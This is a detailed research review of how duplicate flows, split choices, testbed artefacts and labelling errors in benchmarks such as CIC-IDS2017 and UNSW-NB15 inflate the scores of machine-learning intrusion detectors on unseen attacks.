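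In the KDD Cup 99 training file, Tavallaee and colleagues found that 93% of attack records were repeats, compared with 16% of normal ones. Each distinct attack record appeared about 15 times on average. Many researchers had nevertheless drawn both their training and test records at random from this file.

Copies also distort a score when they are all in the test set. A support vector machine, one of the seven methods that Tavallaee and colleagues tried, reached only 65% accuracy on the original test file, largely because it misclassified one very common record. It did better on NSL-KDD, which keeps one copy of each record.

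*Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) argues that a record repeated within the training data reflects how often the behaviour occurs, and that the harm comes from overlap between training and test data. *When Simple Model Just Works* (2025), a study of software that identifies the type of traffic, found duplicates in recordings from live networks, especially among short connections. A researcher who wants to keep the true frequencies can put all copies of a record on the same side of the split instead of deleting them. Keeping the copies also keeps the false-positive rate realistic, since a harmless flow that triggers an alert 10,000 times a day makes far more work for analysts than one that triggers a single alert.

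A search for exact duplicates misses near-copies. Zaro and Campos (2026, *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*) both used the same corrected release of CIC-IDS2017, and their class counts add up to the same 2,099,971 flows. Campos kept the duplicates and Zaro removed them, so comparing the two papers shows which classes contained duplicates.

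| Class | Flows with duplicates | Flows after Zaro's cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 1,594,540 | 1,432,904 |
| Port scans and infiltration | 230,869 | 7,731 |
| Denial of service, including Heartbleed | 171,645 | 171,645 |
| Distributed denial of service | 95,144 | 95,144 |
| FTP and SSH password guessing | 6,933 | 6,933 |
| Botnet | 736 | 736 |
| Web attacks | 104 | 104 |

Cleaning removed 97% of the port-scan and infiltration flows but no password-guessing flows. It probably removed so many port-scan flows because Zaro had already dropped the port number, which is often the only difference between probes. Password-guessing flows are almost as uniform by Flood and colleagues' measure, but presumably differ slightly in timing. A paper that reports removing duplicates may therefore have left all the near-copies in its most important classes.

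To find near-copies, a researcher has to decide how similar two flows must be to count as near-copies. One option is to round the feature values before hashing them. Another is to group flows by a few informative features, as Flood and colleagues did with bytes sent, bytes received and destination port when they inspected the traffic by hand. Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and the simplest way to avoid choosing one is to keep all the flows from a campaign on the same side of the split.

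Flows with identical features but different labels are a separate problem. If seven of ten identical flows are labeled "attack" and three "benign", any detector gets at least three wrong. *SoK* (2026), an audit of datasets for classifying encrypted traffic, calls such a set a conflict group and uses it to compute the highest score any model could reach. Researchers usually discard the whole group. Zaro did this for CIC-IDS2017 and lost only 28 flows, 14 benign and 14 from port scans.

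The dataset in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* had far more conflicts, with 533,528 distinct feature patterns carrying more than one label. Only 905 of them mixed benign and attack flows, so they would hardly affect a detector that just separates attacks from benign traffic. But 451,969 had labels from different attack families, which matters a great deal in a held-out-attack test. If a researcher deletes one family and keeps the other, flows with the same features as some of the deleted ones stay in the training data under a different label. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* discarded all the conflicting patterns.

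### Three ways to divide the flows

The alternatives to a random split keep related flows on the same side, or keep later flows out of training.

| Split | How it works | What it guards against | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Assigns each flow by chance | Testing on the very same record | Labels only |
| By campaign | Puts each campaign wholly in training or wholly in test | Recognising a campaign from its own near-copies | Campaign boundaries, and at least two campaigns per attack class |
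| Time-ordered | Trains on earlier flows and tests on later ones | Learning from the future, and overlooking changes in traffic | Reliable timestamps, and attacks that recur over the period |

The common benchmarks rarely meet the requirements for a campaign split. By Campos's count, each original attack label in CIC-IDS2017 has just one campaign. Campos merged five denial-of-service tools into one class, FTP and SSH guessing into another, and port scans and infiltration into a third, but botnet traffic, distributed denial of service and three kinds of web attack still had only one campaign each. Campos also had to leave out the NetFlow versions of the datasets, because each combines all flows into one file without the time boundaries needed to separate campaigns.

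Merging attacks into one class changes what the test measures. If the password-guessing class consists of one FTP campaign and one SSH campaign, then testing on the SSH campaign means that FTP guessing is the only password guessing in training, as in the SSH example from the earlier sections. A campaign split on CIC-IDS2017 is therefore partly a held-out-attack test with a related attack left in training.

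Researchers can also create more campaigns. Flood and colleagues generated new traffic for the flooding tool Hulk with 60 combinations of network speed and web-page size, where the original traffic had one. The average similarity score fell from 0.98 to 0.89, and the share of near-identical pairs in the most uniform cluster fell from 98% to 62%. Researchers can then train a detector on some runs and test it on others to see whether it recognises Hulk under new conditions.

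Some researchers group flows by a smaller unit than the campaign. Moczkodan and Ragab (2026, *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?*) kept all CIC-IDS2017 flows with the same two addresses, two ports and protocol on the same side of the split. Their random forest had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes with equal weight) of 0.77 under a random split and 0.78 under the grouped one. The similar scores don't show that near-copies were harmless. A password guesser normally opens a new connection from a new port for each attempt, so one campaign yields thousands of groups, and a grouped split still scatters them over both sides.

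Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, came closer to a campaign split by dividing 126 traffic recordings so that none appeared in both the training and test data. They trained the same model, LightGBM, on four sets of features. With features describing only the traffic itself, the detection rate was 94.5% on a random split and 89.3% on the split by recording. The gap was 13 and 14 points with two larger feature sets. It disappeared when the features included exact timestamps, because each type of attack had its own period and the model could learn the dates.

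The random split lowered some scores, though. On the traffic-only features, it gave a precision of 73%, against 87% with recordings kept apart, and a macro-F1 about four points lower. Near-copies cannot easily explain the drop in precision. The mix of attacks in the test set depends on which recordings land there, and macro-F1 varied by about eight points between the three runs, so a four-point difference means little.

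A time-ordered split is closer to real use, since a detector always trains on the past. But it fails on a dataset in which each attack happens once. Moczkodan and Ragab sorted CIC-IDS2017 by time, trained on the first 80% and found only 2 of the 13 classes in the remaining 20%, because most attack types had ended by then. Every model scored a macro-F1 of about 0.5, which reflects the recording timetable more than the quality of the models.

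Sorting by time does not rule out leakage either. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of industrial control system datasets, lists several ways later data can still reach the model. Researchers may scale features using the whole dataset, set the alert threshold using test data, or compute features over time windows that span the boundary between training and test data. El Mahdaouy and colleagues recommend scaling with only past data and adding a delay to running statistics, so a flow does not contribute to its own features.

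### Campos: from 0.997 to 0.596

Campos, of the University of Coimbra, first repeated a common set-up from earlier papers on CIC-IDS2017. With a random 70/30 split, a random forest separated attacks from benign traffic with an F1 score of 0.997. Campos then trained on all but one campaign and tested on the one left out. The best F1 score was now 0.596, from XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The best random forest reached 0.519. XGBoost caught 47% of attack flows, and its reported balanced accuracy (the mean of the detection rate and the share of benign flows it let through) implies false alarms on nearly 3% of benign flows.

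Campos's own results on the corrected dataset suggest that the difference of 0.40 does not measure how much random splits inflate scores.

| Dataset | Random split | Campaign split |
|---|---|---|
| Original CIC-IDS2017 | 0.997 | 0.596 |
| Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Not run | 0.949 |

Correcting the dataset while still keeping campaigns apart raised the best F1 score by 0.35, so faulty labels and badly assembled flows seem to account for much of the drop. These faults can lower scores more under a campaign split than under a random one. If a mislabelled campaign has near-identical flows in both the training and test sets, the model learns the wrong labels and is scored as correct when it repeats them. If the whole campaign is in the test set, the model cannot learn those wrong labels in training.

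The table has no result for a random split of the corrected data, so the results don't show how much of the remaining gap between 0.997 and 0.949 comes from the split. The two stages also differed in other ways. The random-split models used all the benign training flows, default settings and feature preparation copied from earlier papers. For the campaign split, Campos used a random sample of the benign training flows, tuned the settings and limited the depth of the trees.

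On the corrected data, XGBoost's detection rate fell from 91% with trees three levels deep to 77% with trees ten levels deep, while precision stayed at about 99%. Deeper trees can fit finer details of the training flows, and some of those details were presumably specific to particular campaigns. On the original dataset, however, depth hardly affected XGBoost.

Public datasets don't label campaigns, so Campos used the recording day to approximate some of them. Benign traffic formed eight groups in the original dataset and five in the corrected one, so the two campaign-split results use somewhat different divisions. Where necessary, Campos excluded classes with a single campaign when testing whether the detector could identify the type of attack, but does not describe excluding them when testing whether it could tell attacks from benign traffic. If they stayed in, the 0.596 partly reflects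 attacks that had no training examples.

Moczkodan and Ragab show how to separate such effects. They switched from a random to a grouped split and also changed how they padded short sequences. The macro-F1 of their Transformer, a neural network that weighs the elements of a sequence against one another, fell by 0.23. When they changed only the padding and kept the random split, the score was 0.53, compared with 0.55 for the grouped split, so the drop came from the padding rather than the split.

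### Zaro: almost no drop

Zaro compared a random split of the corrected, de-duplicated data with a time-ordered one. For the time-ordered split, Zaro divided each attack family and the benign traffic separately, with the earliest 70% of flows for training and the latest 30% for testing, so that every class appeared in both sets. The table gives the detection rate on known attacks at a threshold meant to flag 1% of benign flows.

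| Model | Random split | Time-ordered split | False-positive rate on later benign flows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 100.0% | 99.5% | 1.6% |
| XGBoost | 100.0% | 99.8% | 1.4% |
| Small neural network | 99.9% | 96.2% | 1.6% |

The two tree-based models lost half a point or less, while the neural network lost nearly four points. Zaro ran each comparison five times. Zaro did not retrain the fourth model, a Transformer, on the time-ordered split.

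### What could reconcile the two results

Most of the apparent contradiction comes from comparing results on different data. Campos's 0.596 was measured on the original dataset, while Zaro used only the corrected one. On corrected data, Campos's best detector caught 91% of attack flows from campaigns it had not trained on and Zaro's random forest caught 99.5% of later flows, which leaves a gap of about eight points to explain instead of fifty.

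The two splits also test a detector differently. Zaro's cut usually falls in the middle of a campaign. The botnet traffic and the distributed denial of service each come from a single campaign, so the model trains on the first part of that campaign and is tested on the rest. Zaro's cleaning removed exact copies, but near-copies remain on both sides of the cut. Campos's split puts the whole campaign in the test set, and for the merged classes that campaign also involves a tool or service that the model has not trained on. A detector can easily pass Zaro's test and do somewhat worse on Campos's.

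Differences in scoring probably contribute too. Campos's best result on corrected data implies a false-positive rate of about 0.4%, compared with 1.4–1.6% for Zaro's models on later traffic, and a stricter threshold misses more attacks. The mix of flows also differs. Nearly half of Campos's attack flows are port scans and infiltration, most of them exact copies. Misclassifying one common record could therefore make Campos's detector miss thousands of flows, just as one record ruined the support vector machine's score on KDD Cup 99. Zaro's test set had at most 5,000 flows per family.

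The evidence so far suggests that near-copies inflate scores on known attacks, probably modestly on the corrected CIC-IDS2017 and more where the data contain labelling errors. Running the same models, with the same features and threshold, on corrected data under all three splits would give a firmer estimate. Zaro notes that a split by session, which would keep related flows together, remains to be done.

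### What a random split does to a held-out attack

If a researcher deletes every flow of a family from the training data, a random split cannot put near-copies of those flows back. Zaro makes this point, which also applies to Campos's objection to random splits. The training data can still contain an identical flow labeled as another family, or a sibling attack, whether or not the split is random.

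The split affects the known-attack score that researchers compare with the held-out score. Suppose a detector catches 60% of a held-out family. If it catches 100% of known attacks under a random split, novelty seems to lower detection by 40 points. If it catches 90% of known attacks from new campaigns, the drop is 30 points, and the other 10 reflect the difficulty of recognising a familiar attack in a new campaign. A reader would draw different conclusions about how much the detector depends on having seen the attack, although the held-out score is the same.

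Benign traffic can leak between training and test sets even when the held-out attack family does not. A random split puts flows from the same simulated user, visiting the same sites in the same hour, in both sets. This makes the benign test traffic unusually familiar, so the detector's false-positive rate looks lower than it would be on next week's traffic. Splitting attacks by recording doesn't prevent this by itself. Roy and Minu kept recordings apart, but 849,395 of their benign flows belonged to no recording in the scheme, and they divided those flows 80/20 separately.

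On a network with a million benign flows a day, a threshold meant to produce 10,000 false alarms would produce roughly 14,000 to 16,000, judging from Zaro's later benign flows. An operator who raised the threshold to get back to 10,000 would catch fewer unseen attacks. Even without that correction, Zaro's average detection rate on held-out families was 3 to 8 points lower under the time-ordered split.

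## What attacks recorded in one test network have in common

Suppose the researcher in the SSH example also deletes the FTP guessing and retrains the classifier. The training data still include port scans, floods and web attacks that the same few machines launched against the same small network in the same week. If those attacks and the SSH guessing share a trait that benign traffic lacks, the classifier can learn that trait and flag the SSH guessing because of it. The held-out score would then be high even though the classifier had learned nothing about how attackers behave.

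A testbed artefact is a regularity caused by how researchers recorded a dataset, not by the attack. When a detector relies on one, this is called shortcut learning. An artefact raises the score on a held-out attack only if that attack shares it with the training attacks and most benign traffic does not. For example, the program that turns packets into flows handles every flow in a dataset, so its effects don't help a detector distinguish attacks from benign traffic unless it treats attack traffic differently.

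*NetSentry* (2022) reports that the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 came from four machines, one running Kali Linux (a version of Linux for security testing) and three running Windows 8.1. Operating systems have different default settings, such as the TCP window (the amount of data a machine offers to receive at once). Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Kali machine opens every connection with a window of 29,200 bytes and only 1% of benign flows do the same. The rule "flag any flow with a window of 29,200" then catches every flow the Kali machine starts, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The rule works equally well on any of that machine's attacks, including one held out of training.

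### Addresses, ports and timestamps

Identifier fields are the easiest artefacts to spot. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) report that the makers of CIC-IDS2017 labelled a flow as an attack if it ran between an attacker's address and a victim's address during that attack's time slot, without checking what the flow contained. A model that receives addresses and timestamps can therefore learn the labelling rule. Goldschmidt and Chudá describe this way of labelling as common and prone to error.

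Engelen and colleagues advise removing the flow identifier, both addresses, the source port and the timestamp before training, but they leave the destination port open to debate. In *Establishing the Contaminating Effect of Metadata Feature Inclusion*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues report experiments that identified the destination port as a prime target for shortcut learning, and they note that many published detectors still use it.

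Newer datasets have the same problem. Roy and Minu found that one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows (677,429 of 680,865) in six of the seven attack categories of their benchmark for internet-connected devices. Exact timestamps, which reveal when each attack was recorded, raised LightGBM's macro-F1 from 92.6% to 99.3%, because a decision tree can isolate a period of time and then separate attacks from other traffic within it. A linear classifier, which can only treat later flows as more or less likely to be attacks than earlier ones, stayed at 90.6%.

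Removing the addresses lowered LightGBM's score by only 0.3 points, from 88.4% to 88.1%, a smaller effect than one would expect from the 99.5% result. Also removing the ports and application details raised the score to 92.6%, but that gain is smaller than the variation between runs.

Timestamps can also inflate a held-out score. CADE is a method meant to detect flows that belong to none of its training classes. Its designers tested it on three attack classes from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, training on two and holding out the third, and left the timestamp in the data. Each attack took place within a narrow time window, so the date alone could make the held-out class look unfamiliar. Flood and colleagues reran the test with and without timestamps, on both the original dataset and a corrected version. The table gives the F1 score for the held-out class.

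| Held-out class | Original, with timestamp | Original, without | Corrected, with timestamp | Corrected, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH password guessing | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Denial of service with Hulk | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Infiltration | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

On the original data, the infiltration score fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero when the timestamp was removed. Flood and colleagues write that performance was severely degraded in every set-up except the original, but their figures show this only for SSH guessing. On corrected data without timestamps, CADE still detected Hulk and infiltration almost perfectly. Part of the apparent dependence on timestamps therefore came from labelling and extraction errors, which made the classes hard to separate by any other means.

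### Time-to-live values in UNSW-NB15

Some traces of the sending machine remain after identifiers are removed. Each packet carries a time-to-live value, which the sender sets and each router lowers by one. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (Atif and Ali, 2026) gives the usual starting values as 64 for Linux and Mac computers, 128 for Windows and 255 for some network equipment. A packet that arrives with a value of 62 probably left a Linux or Mac machine and crossed two routers. The value depends on the sender's software and distance, not on the sender's intentions.

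In UNSW-NB15, different machines produced the benign and the attack traffic, so their time-to-live values differ. Flood and colleagues could separate benign from attack traffic with 98% accuracy using only these values and the protocol. They add that the attacked machines ran a different mix of operating systems from those that received benign traffic.

Flood and colleagues also showed how heavily trained models depend on these fields. They disguised attack flows by rewriting the features as if the traffic used UDP and copying the time-to-live values of benign flows. This fooled every model they tested. AJSMA, a much more sophisticated method proposed earlier by another team, uses a model's internal calculations to disguise attack flows as benign. Its disguises succeeded 79% of the time against neural networks other than the one they were designed for, and 17% of the time against decision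 trees.

The attacks also share a source, because IXIA PerfectStorm drew all nine classes from its library of ready-made "strikes". Holding out one class therefore leaves eight others from the same generator for training. The class names are also poor guides to their contents. Flood and colleagues found that about 98% of the Generic class went to the ports of background services, mostly as DNS lookups (which translate site names into addresses). The Fuzzers class includes routing "attacks" that alter minor details of a protocol and look statistically identical to benign traffic.

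These findings cast doubt on the high held-out scores from this dataset. Sarhan and colleagues' random forest detected 99.6% of held-out backdoor flows, but they apparently left time-to-live in the data, so the forest may have been identifying the generator's machines.

The evidence is mixed, though. Flood and colleagues measured how well the single best feature separates each attack class from benign traffic. Fuzzers had the lowest F1 score, 0.66, and was also the class that Sarhan and colleagues' models missed most often. But Shellcode scored nearly as low, 0.69, and the forest caught 91% of it when it was held out. Repeating the nine runs without the time-to-live fields would show how much those fields contributed.

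### Six recurring faults in seven benchmarks

Flood and colleagues audited seven datasets: CIC-IDS2017, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, UNSW-NB15, the older ISCX 2012, the botnet collection CTU-13, and two datasets of internet-connected devices, ToN-IoT and Bot-IoT. They sorted the flows of more than 65 attack classes into groups of near-copies. They picked an example from each group, found it in the recorded packets, and answered six yes-or-no questions about it. They then devised an automatic measure for each fault.

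| Fault | What goes wrong | How they measured it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor data diversity | An attack class repeats nearly the same behaviour | Average similarity of random pairs of flows | About 80% of UNSW-NB15's Reconnaissance class uses one service, Portmap |
| Highly dependent features | One feature unrelated to the attack's method gives it away | Best F1 score of a random forest trained on a single feature | 1.0 for Hulk in both CIC datasets |
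| Unclear ground truth | Nobody can tell why a flow counts as an attack | Share of flows sent to 14 ports used by background services | 0.98 for Generic in UNSW-NB15 |
| Traffic collapse | The attack fails, so its flows are all alike | Share of near-identical pairs in the most uniform cluster | FTP guessing against a closed port in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
| Artificial diversity | Network faults make identical attacks look varied | Share of packets sent again, normally at most 3% | Over 34% in Bot-IoT and over 15% in CIC-IDS2017 |
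| Wrong labels | The label contradicts the flow's content | Share of flows whose nearest neighbours mostly have another label | 0.81 for Infiltration in CIC-IDS2017 |

Single-feature scores were very high almost everywhere. In CIC-IDS2017, the best single feature for each class gave an F1 score of at least 0.96 for nine of the 12 attack classes large enough to measure. The best feature often had little to do with the attack. For example, the initial TCP window identified Hulk traffic almost perfectly in CSE-CIC-IDS2018 but did not identify any Hulk flows in CIC-IDS2017.

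The web page under attack can be an artefact too. The attacks in every denial-of-service class of CIC-IDS2017 targeted the same page, the Apache web server's default page. About 97% of the attack flows that Flood and colleagues examined received a reply within 1% of 11,595 bytes, and no benign flow did. If a researcher holds out GoldenEye but leaves Hulk in the training data, the model may detect GoldenEye by the size of the reply.

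To test how much this uniformity matters, Flood and colleagues compared LUCID, a neural network that detects flooding attacks, with an ordinary random forest. LUCID uses 100 values per flow, ten features from each of the first ten packets, and the forest used only three totals per flow. Both reached an F1 score of 0.997. Most of the remaining errors were failed connections, and the forest scored 1.0 once Flood and colleagues removed them. LUCID may still be useful on more varied traffic, but that cannot be shown with this dataset.

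Singla and colleagues proposed a way to adapt a detector trained on eight classes of UNSW-NB15 to a ninth, using only 100 flows from the new data. When Flood and colleagues reproduced this with Exploits as the new class, the method reached 88.0% accuracy and an ordinary neural network reached 82%. They then deleted flows that appeared under several class names, along with suspicious time-to-live and timing features. The method's accuracy fell to 83.5%, while the ordinary network's stayed at 82%, or 84.4% with longer training.

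The method's advantage depended on overlap between classes that are supposed to be distinct. The three most common combinations of packet counts in the Exploits class also account for 40% of the Shellcode and Reconnaissance classes. Flood and colleagues concluded that the unmodified UNSW-NB15 dataset is unsuitable for testing whether classifiers generalise between attack categories.

The automatic measures are less precise than the manual audit. The list of background ports produced false alarms on about 20% of cases in CTU-13, where real attacks use those ports. A high single-feature score is also ambiguous, because a flood may really be obvious from its packet rate. *Pillars of Sand*, an earlier poster by Engelen, Flood and colleagues, reported a manual check of 67 attack classes in five datasets. The check found testbed artefacts in 17 classes and highly repetitive traffic in 27. Only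 ten classes had no fault.

Overall, the measures raised warnings about three times as often on the intrusion datasets as on the general-purpose ones used for comparison. Flood and colleagues also reviewed 38 research papers, few of which showed any sign that anyone had looked at the raw packets. They call the faults warning signs, not proof that a result is wrong, and they did not ask the datasets' makers to check the findings.

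### One comparison per feature

Simple rules perform well on more than these seven datasets. In *Castles Built on Sand*, D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023) classified records in 17 security datasets, 14 of network traffic and three of malicious software. For each feature, they found the single cut-off value that best separated attacks from benign records. They then averaged the yes-or-no predictions from all the features that did better than chance. They had already removed metadata such as ports and other features that their earlier work had shown to bias results.

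On the corrected CIC-IDS2017, this method separated most attacks from benign traffic almost perfectly. D'hooge and colleagues also applied it to a larger collection that combines several datasets from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC against benign traffic.

| Attack | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 | Pooled collection |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed denial of service | 0.999 | 0.842 |
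| Denial of service | 0.965 | 0.905 |
| Password guessing | 0.998 | 0.973 |
| Port scan | 0.993 | 0.926 |
| Botnet | 1.000 | 0.979 |
| Web attacks | 0.969 | 0.886 |

Every attack was harder to separate in the pooled data, which D'hooge and colleagues attribute to greater variety. The result is consistent with artefacts, since a cut-off that isolates the attack machines in one test network may not work in another. But the pooled data also contain more tools and more kinds of benign traffic, and the study doesn't show how much each contributes.

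UNSW-NB15 was harder. Before the clean-up, its two best features were both based on time-to-live and had AUROC scores above 0.85. Without them, the best single feature reached 0.78, and the averaged verdicts detected 62% of attacks. The method failed entirely on two datasets, CTU-13 and CIDDS-001, because their few features took the same values for benign and malicious flows.

These rules were trained on the attacks they later detected, so the study does not measure performance on unseen attacks. It also does not show that every useful cut-off is an artefact. It does provide a baseline, because if a single comparison separates botnet traffic from benign traffic almost perfectly, a neural network's 99% score on the same data is little evidence of the network's quality.

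### Errors and corrected releases

Faulty flow records also add artefacts. A TCP connection closes when both sides have sent a packet marked FIN, for "finished", but Engelen and colleagues found that CICFlowMeter ended the flow after the first one. The leftover packets, usually two, became a separate flow with the same label as the original. These fragments made up 25.9% of CIC-IDS2017 and about half of some attack classes.

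A random forest learned to tell one attack class's traffic fragments from another's using features such as header length and window size. Engelen and colleagues traced those differences to the attack tools rather than to any malicious activity. Since the same tool, Patator, produced both the SSH and the FTP password guessing, fragments of one may well have helped a model detect the other.

Engelen and colleagues repaired CICFlowMeter and rebuilt the dataset from the recorded packets. They then relabelled attack flows as "attempted" if the attacker had sent no data, except for port scans. Altogether they reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the records.

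| Class | Original flows | After repairing the flows | After removing attempted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP password guessing | 7,934 | 3,984 | 3,973 |
| SSH password guessing | 5,898 | 2,988 | 2,980 |
| Denial of service with Hulk | 230,124 | 159,048 | 158,469 |
| Denial of service with Slowhttptest | 5,499 | 5,109 | 1,742 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 1,365 | 151 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 679 | 27 |
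| Botnet | 1,956 | 2,208 | 738 |

The paper's count of 447,362 attempted flows is almost certainly a mistake, because it exactly equals the drop in benign flows during the repair step, from 2,271,326 to 1,823,964. The attack classes lost only 9,103 flows in the final step, so the number of attempted attacks is probably close to that.

The corrections changed results for individual attacks far more than the overall score. A random forest's accuracy was 99% on all three versions of the data, but its F1 score rose from 0.60 on the original to 0.99 on the final version for botnet traffic, and from 0.77 to 0.95 for web password guessing. On the original data, the forest had learned to recognise botnet traffic by packets marked RST, which refuse or abort a connection, so it was detecting infected machines' failed attempts to reach their controller.

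The repair could not change the recorded attacks. Engelen and colleagues found that the version of Hulk used in 2017 asks the server to close each connection, although the attack depends on keeping connections open. They consider the whole Hulk class unusable for its intended purpose. The corrected data come from the same four attack machines, and D'hooge and colleagues still call the dataset trivial to classify.

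In a follow-up, *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022) reported many more errors in the attacks, features, documentation and labels of CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They rebuilt the data and published corrected labelling code. In their repository, *CNS2022 Code*, they also tell users to delete one of the 2018 recordings, because it contains the previous day's traffic and produces duplicate flows.

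*NetSentry* notes that two classes in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, FTP guessing and Slowhttptest, contain only connection requests and refusals, so no password was guessed and no slow request was sent. By Flood and colleagues' measure, 56% of Slowhttptest flows have nearest neighbours that mostly belong to the FTP guessing class. A researcher who trains a model on one of these classes and holds out the other is therefore testing it on largely the same refused connections under a different name.

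"Corrected CIC-IDS2017" can mean more than one dataset. Engelen and colleagues' final version has 159,055 port-scan and infiltration flows, but the release Zaro and Campos used has 230,869. A paper should name the release it used so that its results can be compared with others.

### Tests for shortcut features

A researcher can check for shortcuts with little more than the dataset and an ordinary classifier.

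**Train a one-feature rule.** Flood and colleagues and D’hooge and colleagues trained their simple rules on the same class they scored. A held-out test needs a small change:

1. Remove the held-out class from the training data, as in the main test.
2. For each feature, train a small decision tree on that feature alone to separate the remaining attacks from benign traffic.
3. Set each tree's threshold to the false-positive rate of the full detector.
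4. Measure how much of the held-out class each tree catches.

A decision tree works better here than a single cut-off, because the value that gives an attack away may lie in the middle of the range, like the 11,595-byte reply. If the full detector catches 90% of the held-out class and a tree using one feature catches 85%, the researcher should ask whether that feature follows from the attack's method. Flooding produces a high connection rate, but password guessing doesn't require a particular window size. Atif and Ali look more closely at any feature that reaches an F1 score above 0.90 on its own, but they don't remove it automatically.

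One test is to remove the suspect features and score the model again, but Atif and Ali show why this needs care. They removed features in stages from the NetFlow versions of UNSW-NB15 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, then scored the model on both the dataset it had trained on and the other one.

| Features removed | F1 on the same dataset | F1 on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-live | 0.997 | 0.049 |
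| Time-to-live and packet lengths | 0.997 | 0.028 |
| The above, plus TCP flags and window sizes | 0.997 | 0.812 |

The score on the same dataset hardly changed, because the remaining features could substitute for the missing ones. An unchanged score after deleting one feature does not rule out a problem with that feature. Researchers should remove suspect features as a group and check the detection rate on the held-out class instead of the overall score. Atif and Ali chose the last feature set because it did best on the other dataset, so 0.812 probably overestimates performance on a third network.

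Packet length may reveal the test network, but it may also describe the attack. If the detection score falls when packet length is removed, the researcher knows that the model relied on it but still has to work out why.

**Testing whether benign traffic reveals its source.** The researcher takes only benign traffic, labels each flow with the machine that sent it, and trains the same kind of classifier to predict the machine from the same features. With ten equally busy machines, guessing would be right 10% of the time. An accuracy of 12% would mean the features reveal little about the source, while 80% would mean they could also reveal an attack machine. Machines that do different jobs will produce different traffic for legitimate reasons, so it is best to compare machines with similar roles, such as office desktops running different operating systems.

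Testers can score the detector on benign flows from the machines most like the attackers'. If it flags 1% of benign flows overall but 15% of those from Linux desktops, and the attacks came from a Linux machine, it is partly recognising Linux. The "attempted" flows in the corrected CIC-IDS2017 offer a rougher check, since they came from attack runs but delivered no attack. A detector that flags them as often as real attacks may be reacting to the machine, the tool or the failed connection.

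Researchers can also check a trained model for shortcuts. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built TRUSTEE, which turns a trained model into a small decision tree that closely imitates it. If the tree splits first on time-to-live, the model has probably taken a shortcut. Flood and colleagues suggest changing features that an attacker controls to see how quickly detection fails. For password guessing over the web in ISCX 2012, small changes to the number of bytes sent and received quickly lowered the F1 score of a nearly perfect random forest, although the attack had not changed.

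### The case for a fixed network

Keeping the network fixed does let a held-out test isolate the effect of a new attack. If a model trained on UNSW-NB15 misses an attack in CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the cause could be the attack, the benign traffic, the machines or the recording set-up. Atif and Ali found that the two datasets' attack categories overlap only loosely, in denial of service, so a test across them changes nearly everything at once.

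When the network is fixed, its artefacts are the same whether or not the attack class was in training, so they cannot easily explain a large gap between the two scores, such as the 70-point drop on Fuzzers.

The defence is weaker when the two scores are close. If a model catches 99% of an attack after training on it and 98% without, either it generalises well or it recognises the attack machine in both cases. Keeping the network the same does not show which explanation is right, because an artefact found only in attack traffic would produce the same two scores.

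Artefacts can also lower a held-out score. The distributed denial-of-service attack in CIC-IDS2017 came from three machines, presumably the three running Windows 8.1. A model that had learned from the other attacks to recognise the Kali machine could miss this one, and the researcher might wrongly blame the attack's novelty.

The defence holds when a model cannot use the features to tell attack machines from benign ones, and when the claim is limited to new attacks on the same network. The benign-source test can roughly check the first condition. Dataset makers could meet it by having the attack machines also browse the web, send email and log in normally. Flood and colleagues similarly recommend recording normal use of every service under attack. A model would then have to separate SSH password guessing from ordinary SSH logins, ideally from the same machines.

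## Choosing which attacks to hold out: campaign, tool, technique or family

Even if the test network has no artefacts, a held-out score depends on how much the held-out attack differs from the attacks in the training data. In the SSH example, a researcher could hold out a single run of the password guesser, all SSH guessing, or password guessing of every kind. Each choice gives a detection rate for an "unseen attack", but the three rates support different claims.

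### A ladder of novelty

The choices range from holding out an attack that is almost the same as one in training to holding out one that shares little with any of them. A technique is a general way of carrying out an attack, such as guessing passwords, and a tool is a program that does it, such as Patator.

| What is new | Held-out attack | Related traffic left in training | Claim that a high score supports |
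|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Port scans with the firewall rules off (CIC-IDS2017) | Port scans from earlier that afternoon, with the rules on | The detector recognises this tool when someone runs it again |
| Tool | Slowloris (CIC-IDS2017) | Slowhttptest, which attacks in the same way | The detector recognises this technique when an unfamiliar program uses it |
| Technique | SQL injection (CIC-IDS2017) | Other web attacks | The detector recognises an unfamiliar technique within a family it knows |
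| Family | Fuzzers (UNSW-NB15) | The eight other classes | The detector recognises one kind of attack missing from its training |
| Vulnerability | Heartbleed (CIC-IDS2017) | No attack on the same flaw | The detector recognises the exploitation of one flaw it had no examples of |

A high score on one level is no evidence about the levels above it.

Testing on a new campaign requires repeated runs of one tool, which few public datasets contain. An exception is the University of Sannio's *USB-IDS-1*, which has 16 files of attack flows, each recording one denial-of-service tool against a server with a particular defence or none. A researcher can train a detector on attacks by one of these tools, Hulk, against an undefended server and test it on Hulk attacks against a defended one.

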